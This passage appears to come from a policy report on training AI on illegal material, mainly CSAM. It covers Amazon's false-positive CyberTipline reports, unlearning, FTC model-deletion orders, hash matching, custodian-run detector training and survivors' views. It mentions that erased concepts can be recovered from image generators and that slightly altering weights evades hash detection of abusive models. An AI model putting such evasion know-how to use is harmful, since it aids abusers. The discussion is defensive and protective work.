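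Pfefferkorn's letter at first described all 380,000 reports as known CSAM, which was also wrong. Amazon had told Bloomberg that it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold". Perceptual hashing compares the hashes of two pictures, and the user sets the threshold for how similar they must be to count as a match. A looser threshold catches more altered copies of abuse images but also more harmless pictures that look similar.

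In its April letter to Senator Grassley, Amazon said that 99.60% of its 1,098,047 detections in 2025 were false positives and that it had retracted those reports. It had also given NCMEC any web addresses it had for the 4,376 confirmed items.

So the million reports are not evidence of a million abuse images or of a surge in AI-generated ones. Some later accounts still include them. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published three weeks before Amazon's letter, counts 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI in 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon. Of the remaining reports, more than 7,000 involved users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM, and over 145,000 involved users altering CSAM files with AI tools. For another 133,000, NCMEC could not tell how anyone had used AI.

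EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* covers a more careful analysis by Childlight, a child-safety research institute, which warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. But Childlight's index attributes the 1.1 million reports to content that Amazon's "model found", when an automated scan had flagged the content and nearly all of it was harmless. AI-generated abuse is a growing problem, but the Internet Watch Foundation's counts of images assessed by its analysts are much better evidence of that than these reports.

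Amazon's scanner was not as bad as 99.60% makes it sound. The company scanned billions of items. Even if the total was only two billion, the scanner wrongly flagged about one harmless item in 1,800. Most flags were still wrong because CSAM was so much rarer than that in the data. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is:

precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 4,376 ÷ 1,098,047 ≈ 0.4%

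The acceptable rate of false positives depends on what the developer does with flagged files. In filtering, each false positive removes one harmless picture out of billions, so a loose threshold makes sense. In reporting, it wastes investigators' time and could direct suspicion at innocent people. Using Amazon's flags as labels to train a detector would ruin the training data, because about 250 harmless files would be labelled as CSAM for every real example. Someone with legal authority to view the files would have to review them first.

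The review also covered only what the scanner had flagged, so it shows how many alarms were false but not how much CSAM the scanner missed.

### Open and closed datasets

| Dataset | Who found the material | What was found | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | Outside researchers | Slurs as labels, non-consensual photographs | Private copies and derived datasets |
| LAION-5B | Outside researchers | 1,008 validated links to CSAM | Downloaded pictures, models and their derivatives |
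| NudeNet | A child-protection charity | Nearly 680 known or suspected harmful images of minors | Private copies and classifiers |
| Amazon's training data | The company | 4,376 confirmed items of CSAM | Amazon says it removed everything flagged before training |

Publishing the datasets made the first three audits possible, but it also distributed the harmful material. Amazon had not published its data, so it could remove files before training without having to track down outside copies. However, the public learned what Amazon's scans had found only because NCMEC released a puzzling statistic and journalists investigated it.

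LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. The case of its own dataset only partly supports this, since people were downloading the pictures for more than a year between its release and Thiel's report. But nobody could have made the same discovery about a closed dataset. Prabhu and Birhane faced this problem with JFT-300M, a collection of more than 300 million images that Google had used in well-known research but had not published. They had found non-consensual pictures of children in Open Images, a related public dataset, and could only suspect that JFT-300M contained more.

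Outsiders still rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that scans of their training data found potential CSAM, which they reported. Anthropic said it scanned but had not reported any from its training data, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. These answers are hard to compare because a company may report less CSAM if its data is cleaner or if it searches less thoroughly.

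In August 2026, abuse survivors sued xAI, alleging that it had trained its chatbot Grok on real images of their abuse. According to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*, they base this claim partly on xAI's terms of service, which treat posts on the social network X as training material, and on abuse images found on X. This evidence makes the claim plausible, but they cannot prove it without seeing the training data, which a court could order xAI to disclose.

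A dataset can be audited without being made public. LAION identified the links to remove by comparing hashes, without anyone opening the pictures, and a company could let an outside body do the same with private data. This check would help find known CSAM but would not have uncovered the labels in Tiny Images.

### Why deleting data does not change the model

A model does not consult its training data after training, so deleting the data leaves it exactly as it was. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples. In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

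θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t), x(t))

Here θ(t) is the parameters after *t* steps and x(t) is the next batch of examples. L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the size of the step. A developer who later discovers an abuse image in one batch can't simply reverse that step, because every later step started from parameters that the image had already changed.

The reliable solution is to train a new model without the image, which can be extremely expensive. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in which the developer divides the data among several smaller models and combines their answers. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. However, the developer has to plan for this from the start, and each small model learns from less data.

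Most research on unlearning instead tries to edit the finished model. The results tend to be fragile. Jin and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning reversed most of a leading method's effect on a language model.

Image generators have the same weakness. In 2023 Minh Pham and colleagues showed that concepts could be recovered after several erasure methods had been applied. Without changing the edited model's parameters, they found an artificial "word" that made it draw the erased concept again. A year later, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning an edited generator on unrelated pictures could accidentally bring erased concepts back. Both results suggest that the methods mostly stop the usual prompts from producing a concept but leave much of the model's ability to draw it.

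More durable methods may be possible. In 2025 Bruce Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a language model, then trained a partly randomised copy to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The copy was much harder to retrain for the unwanted ability. But this method requires much of the computing power needed to train a new model, and only someone willing to replace the old model can use it.

Even perfect unlearning of the 1,008 validated items might not stop Stable Diffusion from producing similar material, because it could still combine concepts learned from lawful pictures. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued in 2024 that removing the influence of specific data and preventing a type of output are separate goals, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other. A survivor may want the data's influence removed even if the model's output doesn't visibly change, while potential future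 victims need the harmful output prevented.

A developer who deliberately trains a model on harmful content can't count on being able to undo it if it goes badly. The developer can delete the files and retire the model, but has no dependable way to keep the model and remove what it learned from that content.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over illegal profits. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to a 2019 order requiring Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived from data it had improperly taken from Facebook users.

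The 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company, set out the remedy in more detail. Everalbum had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave it 90 days to destroy any models developed "in whole or in part" using biometric information collected from users of its app, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. Because the order included models developed only "in part" with this information, the company could not keep a model by showing that most of its training data was lawful. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve as evidence.

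The FTC used data-deletion remedies fairly often under Lina Khan, who chaired it until January 2025, but has recently been more reluctant. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although he added that all options remained available. The same day, the FTC had announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which gave users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement required no deletions.

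Clarifai deleted the data even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), the company certified in April that it had destroyed three million photographs, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. By then 12 years had passed, and Clarifai did not say how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

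These cases concerned broken promises about privacy. The FTC does not appear to have ordered a company to delete a model because its training data contained CSAM. It might have grounds to do so if a developer publicly claimed to have removed such material but had knowingly kept it, since that claim would be deceptive.

In July 2026, victims suing xAI in a class action added Stability AI as a defendant. They allege that Stability AI released an early Stable Diffusion model knowing that its training data included CSAM, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*. They are seeking damages and an injunction, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

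An order of either kind works best against a closed model, because the company can delete every copy. It would achieve much less against Stable Diffusion. A court could stop Stability AI from distributing the early versions, but thousands of people already have the weights, and most would never be parties to the case.

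## How child-protection and moderation bodies hold illegal material

Hotlines and police forces keep large collections of CSAM and use them to find more of it, so their experience is a good test of the containment premise. Their experience also matters to developers, because a company can sometimes obtain a detector trained on CSAM without receiving any of the images.

### Who may hold, train on and generate CSAM

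Kale and colleagues summarise what four groups may do, mainly under American law:

| Group | Hold CSAM | Receive hashes of it | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers can handle CSAM only in limited cases. They can preserve what they report to NCMEC, sometimes extract embeddings from CSAM on their own platforms, and work with the police or a hotline, which can grant narrow, secure access for building detection tools. The table has no row for university researchers. Unless a hotline or police force takes them on as partners, they presumably count as the general public and cannot obtain even the hashes.

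Custodians get their authority in different ways. Congress gave NCMEC its role by statute. The IWF is a charity whose analysts rely on a memorandum in which British prosecutors and police chiefs explain when they will accept that someone handled abuse images to prevent crime.

### Matching known images

The simplest way to use a collection without sharing it is to send out hashes. To catch altered copies, platforms rely on perceptual hashes, such as PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019. PDQ shrinks a picture to a grid of 64 by 64 grey squares and calculates 256 numbers that describe its broad pattern of light and dark. Each number becomes a 1 if it is above the median and a 0 if it is not. To compare two pictures, a program counts the differences between their hashes:

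d(a, b) = number of positions, out of 256, at which a and b differ

The body holding the images computes their hashes and sends the list to platforms, which check each upload against it. American law lets NCMEC give platforms these hashes, but not the images. Hashes of the same photograph at two sizes differ in few or no positions, while those of unrelated pictures usually differ in about 128. Facebook's engineers suggested treating a difference of 31 or fewer positions as a match.

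*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) tested this method and its video counterpart on files from real investigations. The researchers worked at AiLECS, a joint laboratory of the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, so they could use files the police already held.

In 2014 the Home Office launched Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, a national police archive. When officers seize a computer, they compare its files with the database and need to examine only those without a match. They grade new images by severity, and a grade is treated as reliable once several forces have agreed on it. In 2021 the IWF began assessing and hashing two million of the most serious images so that technology companies could block them. The Home Office has also tested an algorithm that grades images automatically, which is possible because the database holds both the original images and their grades.

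The technology companies' shared database of terrorist content stores hashes of the material but not the material itself. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced it in 2016, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body they founded the next year, now runs it. A member that finds a beheading video can add its hash to the database, and other members can then look for copies. Each company decides for itself whether to remove a match.

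This arrangement contains the material well because there is no central collection to steal. But nobody can train a classifier on the hashes, and outsiders who doubt an entry can't check it against the original. That is a serious drawback for terrorist content, because the same clip can be propaganda on one page and evidence of a war crime on another. Human rights groups have complained about this for years. A central archive would be legally easier to create for terrorist videos than for CSAM, at least in the United States, where it is lawful to hold terrorist videos.

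Platforms also use hashes to block image generators that offenders have adapted to produce CSAM. Kale and colleagues note that a cryptographic hash detects only an exact copy of such a model, so an offender can evade detection by slightly changing the weights. Compiling the list of hashes can also mean visiting dark-web sites devoted to child abuse. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), supported by the UK's AI Security Institute, looks for signs of abusive training in the weights of the small add-on files that offenders use.

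### Training a detector inside a custodian's systems

A hash list cannot identify an image that nobody has reported. In Forensic Focus' *Dr. Rebecca Portnoff, Head of Data Science, Thorn*, Kale's co-author Portnoff explains that a new abuse image may circulate for weeks, months or even years before anyone finds it, while the child in it may still be living with the abuser. A classifier can flag such an image the first time it appears, but it must be trained on examples.

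Thorn, an American charity that builds child-protection technology, trains its classifier partly on verified CSAM that NCMEC provides through the CyberTipline programme. The classifier sorts files into CSAM, adult pornography and harmless material, so engineers can do most of their work on lawful files. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says Thorn keeps its harmless training data in an ordinary commercial cloud.

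For the illegal category, engineers can work with a custodian like this:

1. The engineers write a training program and try it out on lawful images.
2. They send the program to a hotline or police force.
3. The custodian's staff run it on their own computers, using images that analysts have already verified and labelled.
4. The custodian returns the results, and perhaps the trained classifier, but no images.
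5. The engineers revise the program and send it back.

Another method separates the images from the training. The custodian, or a platform that has detected CSAM on its own service, passes each image through an existing vision model and keeps only the embedding, *z*. The engineers then train a small classifier on the embeddings:

p = σ(w · z + b)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the image is CSAM, *w* and *b* are the numbers the classifier learns, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The engineers can repeat this training many times in an afternoon without anyone opening the images again. However, the classifier can use only the information that the vision model stored in the embeddings. If the embeddings omit a detail that distinguishes a teenager from an adult, further training on them cannot recover it. The custodian also has to choose a vision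 model whose embeddings nobody can turn back into recognisable pictures.

Some cryptographers have proposed training on pooled images that no single organisation can see. *FALCON* (2020) uses detecting child abuse images as its motivating example. Its method splits each pixel value, *x*, into three random-looking numbers:

x = s1 + s2 + s3 (mod N)

Three computers each hold two of the three numbers. No computer can recover the pixel alone, but together they can train a classifier by exchanging partial results. Any two owners could combine their numbers to reconstruct the image, so the owners must be organisations with little reason to collude. The researchers tested the system on ordinary public image sets, not on CSAM. The law might still treat the pieces as data "capable of conversion into a visual image", so a company would be unwise to hold them without the legal authority it would need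 for the picture itself.

### Slow work and limited feedback

Engineers normally improve a classifier by looking at its mistakes. Suppose a custodian runs a new version on 2,000 abuse images and reports that it missed 300. If the engineers could see the images, they might notice within minutes that most of the 300 are dark frames from videos. Without access, they know only that the classifier found 85%, and have to ask the custodian's staff what the missed images have in common.

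David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, says in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) that when a model performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM. He called coordinating with outsiders "probably one of the most unique challenges to this work" and said it limits how quickly the team can proceed. Thorn also avoids some research on generative models because its staff are unsure which parts are legally risky.

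Thorn's customers also submit harmless files that the classifier wrongly flagged, and Thorn adds them to the training data. This probably does more to reduce false alarms than missed images, because customers often don't know when the classifier has missed an abuse image, and they cannot lawfully send it to Thorn if they do.

Customers also have trouble judging how good a detector is, because no standard CSAM test set exists. Without one, outsiders can't easily compare a detector trained on CSAM with one trained only on lawful material. That comparison would settle whether the illegal images are necessary for training.

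These constraints mainly slow the work. Thorn has a working classifier and has kept improving it since 2020. A developer that says it must have its own copy of the images usually wants one for convenience, because a custodian can run the same training program, though more slowly.

### Proxy concepts, donated photographs and file names

A developer with no custodian to work with can use substitutes such as proxy concepts, which are harmless features that stand in for illegal ones, like the glasses in Creţu and colleagues' experiment. Kale and colleagues, also using glasses, trained small image generators on 4,000 pictures of blonde people without glasses and a varying number of pictures of other people with them, to see how many of the latter it took before a generator drew a blonde person in glasses. With 750 pictures of people in glasses, it did so about 0.1% of the time, and with 1,000,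 about 1.5%.

That sharp rise suggests that a developer might prevent a model from combining two features by removing enough training pictures of one of them. But in a second test, the researchers switched to black hair and steered the generator towards one feature first and then the other. It produced the combination 9% of the time after training on only 64 pictures of glasses, and 27% of the time after training on 250. A developer who tests a filtered model with ordinary prompts could therefore greatly underestimate what a determined user can get from it.

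Proxy experiments can show how combination works and which defences fail, but their numerical results, like those of Creţu and colleagues, do not apply to CSAM. The models here were also small, at 295 million parameters, and used pictures only 128 pixels wide.

A detector also has to tell children from adults, and donated childhood photographs can help train it to do that. Researchers usually take pictures of children from the web without asking anyone. In 2022 AiLECS began asking adults to contribute photographs of themselves as children through a campaign called My Pictures Matter, and it hopes to collect 100,000. Because the donors are adults, they can consent for themselves, unlike children whose pictures are taken from the web.

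The photographs can help a classifier estimate age, but they contain no abuse, so researchers can't use them to test how well it recognises abuse. Volunteers may also differ from the children whom offenders photograph. Many donors grew up before smartphones, so a model trained on their scanned prints might do worse on modern video. Researchers could correct some of this by seeking donors of particular ages and backgrounds.

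A third substitute is to train on file metadata, such as file names and folder paths, instead of pictures. Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) did this in *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*. They argue that metadata is not a record of a crime and carries no legal restrictions. On harmless data unlike its training set, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.5% of files.

That rate may be acceptable to an investigator deciding where to look first on a seized laptop, where 100,000 harmless files would produce about 500 false alarms. A crawl of a billion files would produce about five million false alarms. A suspicious name also doesn't prove that a file contains abuse, and offenders can rename files. The researchers recognised the risk of renaming and proposed ways to test detectors against deliberate evasion.

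### Commercial storage for police evidence

Police increasingly need cloud storage because a single investigation can involve terabytes of video, but a cloud company that stored CSAM for them risked prosecution. The REPORT Act had already protected NCMEC's vendors, and the Safe Cloud Storage Act extends similar protection to vendors working for police and prosecutors. In *Blackburn, Klobuchar Bill to Strengthen Investigation of Child Exploitation Passes Senate* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn argued that people helping the police must be able to store this evidence securely.

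The Senate passed its version, S. 3023, on 20 May 2026. The president signed the House version, H.R. 7834, into law on 2 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* sets conditions much like those for NCMEC's vendors, including encryption, minimal staff access, a yearly security audit and loss of protection for vendors that are negligent. Police vendors must also keep a list of every employee who has had access. The files must stay in the United States unless the police agency considers a transfer necessary for an investigation and agrees to it.

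A vendor may open the files only with the agency's consent, and only for maintenance, technical assistance and "forensic tool processing support". That would cover running an existing classifier on seized files, but not training a new one to sell to other customers. The police have more freedom, because the bill does not limit an agency's own "bona fide use" of the evidence. An agency could argue that training a detector for its investigators on a vendor's computers is such a use. But the bill does not mention training, so a cautious vendor would want written advice from the Justice Department first.

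*Rep. Laurel Lee's Safe Cloud Storage Act Advances* (2026), from Lee's office, describes the bill's vendors as vetted. Bureaucracy Times' *The Safe Cloud Storage Act's "Approved Vendors" Are Approved by Nobody* (2026) objects that the government does not certify them. A company needs only a contract with a police agency and a notification letter to the Justice Department. The Senate text allows the letter to arrive up to 30 days after the contract starts.

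The headline exaggerates a little, because an agency has to choose the vendor and the Senate text requires the agency to follow FBI security policy when storing the evidence. But a small county police force may not be able to judge a cloud company's security, and no one with more expertise has to approve its choice.

### Conditions the custodians share

Hotlines, police databases and approved vendors work under broadly similar conditions. A named body is responsible for the files and holds them for a fixed purpose, such as identifying victims or blocking copies. Few employees can open the files, and good custodians record who does. Outsiders also check the work, but what they check varies widely. Independent inspectors review the IWF's hotline. Under the Senate text, an auditor examines a vendor's cybersecurity but not whether each employee had a good reason to open a file.

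Limits on how long material may be kept are the least consistent of these conditions. American platforms must preserve reported material for a year and may keep it longer for child protection. The Senate text sets only a minimum period for police evidence. Where no other rule applies, an agency must keep the evidence at least until the deadline for prosecution passes or the offender's sentence ends. Federal CSAM offences have no deadline for prosecution, so the agency could have to keep the evidence indefinitely. A long period makes sense for evidence that might free an innocent prisoner or identify a child years later. It is harder to justify for a training set, which a custodian can usually delete once it has a newer and better one.

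No leak of abuse images from NCMEC or the IWF appears to have become public, though outsiders might never hear of a small one. It is therefore plausible that a specialist body with legal authority and trained staff can contain such material, but less plausible that a laboratory can do so with a restricted folder set up for one project.

### Errors, secrecy and generators

Hash lists contain mistakes, and one wrong entry can affect every platform that uses the list. In 2023 NCMEC hired an outside company, Concentrix, to check its list, and the auditors confirmed 99.99% of the images and videos they reviewed as CSAM. At that rate, a list of a million items would contain about 100 errors. Some disputed entries are matters of judgement. In 2008 the IWF added a Wikipedia page to its list of blocked web addresses because the page showed the cover of a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, which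 featured a naked girl. British internet providers blocked the page. The IWF reversed its decision four days later, citing the picture's age and wide availability, but maintained that the picture was potentially illegal.

Outsiders can rarely find such errors because they can't view the images, and publishing the hashes would let offenders test which of their files platforms can detect. Apple proposed a partial solution in 2021 as part of a plan to scan photographs that users uploaded to its cloud. It would have used only hashes supplied independently by at least two child-protection organisations in different countries. Apple abandoned the plan after criticism from privacy advocates, but other companies could still use the two-source rule. The rule would reduce mistakes and make it harder for one government to slip in a political image, but it would also leave out genuine abuse images that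 only one hotline had seen.

These arrangements suit detectors, whose normal output reveals none of the training images, although a skilled attacker might extract some information about them. They would not be enough for a generator trained on the same images, because anyone who obtained its weights could create new pictures of the same children, even if locked servers and access logs protected the original files.

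## What is owed to victims, targeted groups and workers

The last premise of the inclusion argument is that using the material wrongs nobody. This is hardest to defend for CSAM, because real abuse images record a crime against a child who had no say in whether they were made.

### How training could wrong someone

Critics make three separate claims about training on CSAM: that it wrongs the person in the image, that it makes the developer complicit in the abuse, and that it harms other people. The argument about the person in the image goes like this:

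1. People have a right to decide who uses images of their own sexual abuse.
2. Training a model on an image is a use of it.
3. The person in the image has not agreed to this use.
4. Training therefore wrongs that person, unless something important enough overrides the right.

Training on a victim's image could wrong her even if nobody looks at it during training and she never finds out, just as a landlord who secretly films a tenant in the shower wrongs her even if she never learns of it. A developer's stronger objection is that computing a hash also uses the image, yet survivors' groups campaign for hash matching. But survivors have asked for hash matching, and hardly anyone has consulted them about training. If that is the relevant difference, whether training wrongs them depends largely on what they would say.

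The complicity argument looks backwards, to the original crime:

1. The abuse that produced the image was a serious crime.
2. Anyone who knowingly benefits from a crime shares responsibility for it.
3. A developer who trains on the image benefits from the crime.
4. The developer therefore shares responsibility for the abuse.

The second premise is the weak point, because benefiting from a crime seems to make someone complicit only if they also reward the criminal, encourage more crimes or join in one that is still going on. A surgeon who transplants a murder victim's kidney benefits from the murder but is not an accomplice. In the late 1940s, by contrast, the US government rewarded Japanese scientists who had killed prisoners in biological weapons research by giving them immunity in exchange for their data. A developer who bought abuse images would similarly reward abusers, but a hotline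 that trains a detector on images it already holds pays them nothing.

Distributing abuse images is a continuing crime, and a developer can take part in it by accident. Torrent users share the files they download, so researchers who got the NudeNet dataset by torrent may have passed abuse images on to strangers.

According to the claim about harm to others, a use is wrong if it foreseeably hurts people and the developer could reasonably have avoided this. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe a market in which customers order custom abuse images and offenders distribute models built to make them. They also argue that synthetic images may draw in people who had previously resisted offending. These are strong reasons against training a generator on CSAM, but they hardly apply to a detector, which produces no images. The main objection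 is that the harms depend on circumstances, so good safeguards could prevent many of them, but people who never agreed to the use would still have a complaint.

### Nazi medical data

Doctors have faced a similar problem with data from Nazi experiments. In 1942 and 1943, experimenters at the Dachau concentration camp immersed about 300 prisoners in ice water to learn how to save German pilots who came down in cold seas. Dozens of the prisoners died. *Nazi Data*, a case study in medical ethics, describes a fictional hypothermia researcher, Dr. A, who believes the results are reliable. The data cover body temperatures to which he could not and would not cool his own subjects, but he is appalled that his published work might be linked to these crimes.

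Dr. A's dilemma arises only if the data are useful. Robert Berger, an American surgeon, reviewed the Dachau experiments in 1990 and concluded that poor design and inconsistent records made the results worthless. The Conversation's *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?* argues that this kind of answer deflects the ethical question, because immoral experimenters can still produce sound data, and that some of the hypothermia results are usable. Developers should still settle first whether the data would help. A developer who wants to train an image generator on CSAM does not face Dr. A's dilemma, because there is no good evidence that the images would make it safer.

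In *The echo of Nuremberg* (1991), Stephen Post argued that using the Nazi data would violate the victims' rights. He noted that the publication of the hypothermia results had offended many Holocaust survivors. Utilitarians reply that discarding useful results helps no victim and may lead to more deaths. *Indignity of Nazi data* (Farahani and Janhonen, 2024) examines the possible response that using the data insults the dignity of the people the Nazis exploited, even though they are dead.

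In 1984, Kristine Moe thought researchers could use data from unethical experiments if they did so with regret and openly acknowledged the horror that produced it. The current ethics code for American doctors is similar. Under it, doctors who rely on such data should disclose its origin, describe the experiments as unethical, have a compelling reason such as saving lives when no other data exists, and pay respect to the victims.

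The Pernkopf anatomical atlas is a closer parallel to CSAM, because its pictures may show the victims themselves. Eduard Pernkopf, a committed Nazi, ran the anatomy institute in Vienna, which received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed people. Up to half of the atlas's roughly 800 plates may depict them. The publisher stopped printing it, but some surgeons still use it because its pictures of nerves are unusually detailed.

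Susan Mackinnon, one of those surgeons, helped raise the question of whether surgeons should use the plates. Polak (2021), in *The Vienna Protocol*, concluded from Jewish law that they could use them to help patients if they made the history known. *Ethical considerations in the use of Pernkopf's Atlas of Anatomy* (2019) points out that earlier guidelines had not included the victims' voice. Polak, a rabbi who survived the camps as a child, could speak with some authority. But many of the people executed in Vienna were political opponents of the Nazis who were not Jewish, and none of them had chosen him to represent them.

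Woodman describes a survey in which 182 people were told the atlas's history and asked whether they would use it. Of these, 69% were comfortable doing so. After reading about conditions for ethical use, 76% of those who had been uncomfortable or undecided became comfortable. The survey measured acceptance among potential users, who are the people who benefit. An AI company should likewise be careful about treating its engineers' approval of a safeguard as evidence that victims would accept it.

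### Where the comparison fails

Training a detector on CSAM resembles both cases in that a crime produced the material, the victims did not consent, and using it might prevent harm to others. But abuse images are still circulating, whereas the Dachau experiments ended more than 80 years ago and reading their results does not repeat them. In *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors*, a review of research on technology-assisted abuse, one survivor says, "You can delete it, but it's never fully deleted." The US Supreme Court recognised this kind of continuing harm in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), when it held that someone who possesses a victim's images can owe her a share of her losses.

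Polak and Post had to reason on behalf of people who were mostly dead. Many CSAM victims are alive and can speak for themselves, so there is less excuse for deciding without them. Asking them is still difficult, because police have never identified many of the children, others are too young to decide, and some adults do not know that images of them exist. Suzanne Ost and Alisdair Gillespie argued in 2019 that telling such adults would probably do more harm than good, but they had not interviewed victims and called for research that would do so.

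An image generator trained on abuse images can depict a victim again, whereas reusing a table of body temperatures from freezing experiments does not repeat the experiments. David Thiel, who found the abuse images in LAION-5B, told CKPG Today (*'Slap in the face'*, 2023) that training on them could make some generated images somewhat resemble a known victim. McQue (2024) reports in *Child predators are using AI to create sexual images* that offenders already use AI to make new pictures of past victims, and fixate on those they regard as "stars". The difference matters much less for a detector, which does not generate images.

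Training also makes consent hard to withdraw. If a survivor agrees to the use of an image for training and later regrets it, deleting the image does not change a model already trained on it.

### What survivors have said

Ballin, Humphries and colleagues (2025), in *Survivor Perspectives on Institutional Use of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, looked for studies of what survivors know and think about how police, courts, researchers and companies use their images, and found no substantial ones. Another researcher had already asked in 2005 whether victims should be able to have their images removed from police databases.

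The same group then carried out its own study, Monash University's *Handle with care*, based on interviews with 13 survivors and 11 professionals and on 87 anonymous survey responses. The participants wrote in a joint statement that even lawful use "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". The researchers recommended that survivors be able to opt in to notifications about their images and to record lasting statements about the impact. Kelly Humphries, a survivor and former police officer on the team, said some survivors want to be informed and involved while others do not. The sample is too small to show how common each view is.

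Survivors' organisations have been much clearer about detection. Phoenix 11, a group of women whose abuse was recorded as children, supported Apple's 2021 plan to scan photographs for known CSAM. They objected only that Apple would not act until it had found 30 matches. They said scanning tools gave them "profound hope", but also that anyone who accesses, possesses or shares an image of their abuse violates their privacy. In their 2024 statement, *Don't Leave CSAM Victims Behind in Legislative Efforts*, they called on governments to require detection of known images even on encrypted services.

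Neither statement mentions training AI. Taken literally, their objection to possession would cover a training set as well as the collections hotlines use to compute hashes. They presumably accept that a hotline has to hold the images, but their support for scanning does not amount to permission for every safety use.

Other requests from the survivors' movement seem to require training. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Experiences of child sexual abuse material survivors* calls for platforms to detect and block images that the authorities have not yet seen, which would take classifiers, human reviewers or both.

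People who work with victims have criticised AI training more directly. When researchers found victims' pictures in LAION-5B, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection called it "another slap in the face to victims". Hany Farid, who helped create PhotoDNA, raised a similar objection to NudeNet, whose data was collected for a protective purpose. In *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, he says that the victims almost certainly did not consent and that noble ends "don't justify the means in this case". Both objected to images that nobody had screened out, so their remarks do not show what they would think of a detector that a hotline trained under supervision.

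Ballin and colleagues quote a lawyer for abused children who said several clients would have welcomed police use of their images to catch abusers. The lawyer added that consulting victims would give them back some of the control their abusers had taken. Some uses would be harder for victims to support, such as undercover officers showing real images to offenders to gain their trust, as Australian police have done.

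### Why refusing can also be wrong

Suppose a hotline holds 100,000 verified abuse images, and a classifier trained on them could find new pictures of a child who is still being abused. If the hotline refuses to train the classifier out of respect for past victims, that child may be abused for longer as a result. This is the strongest ethical case for deliberately training on such images. It doesn't depend on treating past victims as unimportant, and many of them campaign to prevent such abuse.

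Critics can reply that we usually may not use one person without consent for a chance to save another. Doctors, for example, may not take a kidney from an unwilling donor, even to save a life. But training inside a hotline's own systems is far less invasive than surgery, and police already use abuse images as evidence without needing the victim's permission.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard. The hiker does nothing wrong overall, but still owes the owner compensation for the damage. Similarly, a hotline might be justified in training a detector but still owe the people in the images an honest account of what it did, support if they want it, and a serious response if they object. On this view, the inclusion argument can succeed even if someone has a complaint, provided that the use is important enough to override the complaint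 and the developer meets the obligations that remain.

Feinberg's hiker had nowhere else to go, but an AI company that could send its training program to a hotline has no emergency that justifies keeping its own copy of the images.

Lawful substitutes can raise milder versions of the same problem. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to identify, without generating any CSAM, image models that can produce it. To develop it, the researchers trained models on sexual pictures of adults from the internet, after removing anything that Thorn's software flagged as possible CSAM. They acknowledge that some of the adults may not have consented to the pictures, and promise to delete the datasets and the models specialised on them on publication.

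Public availability is also a poor guide to consent, since a seven-year-old with a public account has probably not thought about AI research. Creţu and colleagues needed photographs of one child to test how easily someone could adapt an image generator to depict a specific person. They used public pictures from a celebrity child's social media, believing at the time that the child had consented to the pictures being public because they had been posted. They now write that researchers should ideally ask both the child and a parent.

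### Hateful text and weapons information

Racist forum posts often target a group rather than a particular person whose permission a developer could seek. A post that abuses a named woman is an exception, because she has much the same complaint as someone in a photograph. If a post attacks Muslims in general, no organisation can give or refuse consent for all of them. Some may want developers to keep such posts to improve detectors, while others may resent a company collecting abuse of them for its own product. Their strongest interest is probably in whether a detector protects them without silencing them and whether a chatbot repeats the abuse.

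Some hateful material depicts its victims. The Duluth postcard that Maini and colleagues turned into a conversation shows the bodies of Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie, whom a white mob lynched in 1920. Descendants may have a claim to be heard about such pictures. Tamara Lanier sued Harvard over photographs that a Harvard scientist had commissioned for racist research. They show enslaved people whom she identifies as her ancestors. In 2022 the highest court in Massachusetts rejected her claim to own the photographs but let her sue for emotional distress. In 2025 Harvard agreed to hand them over to a museum.

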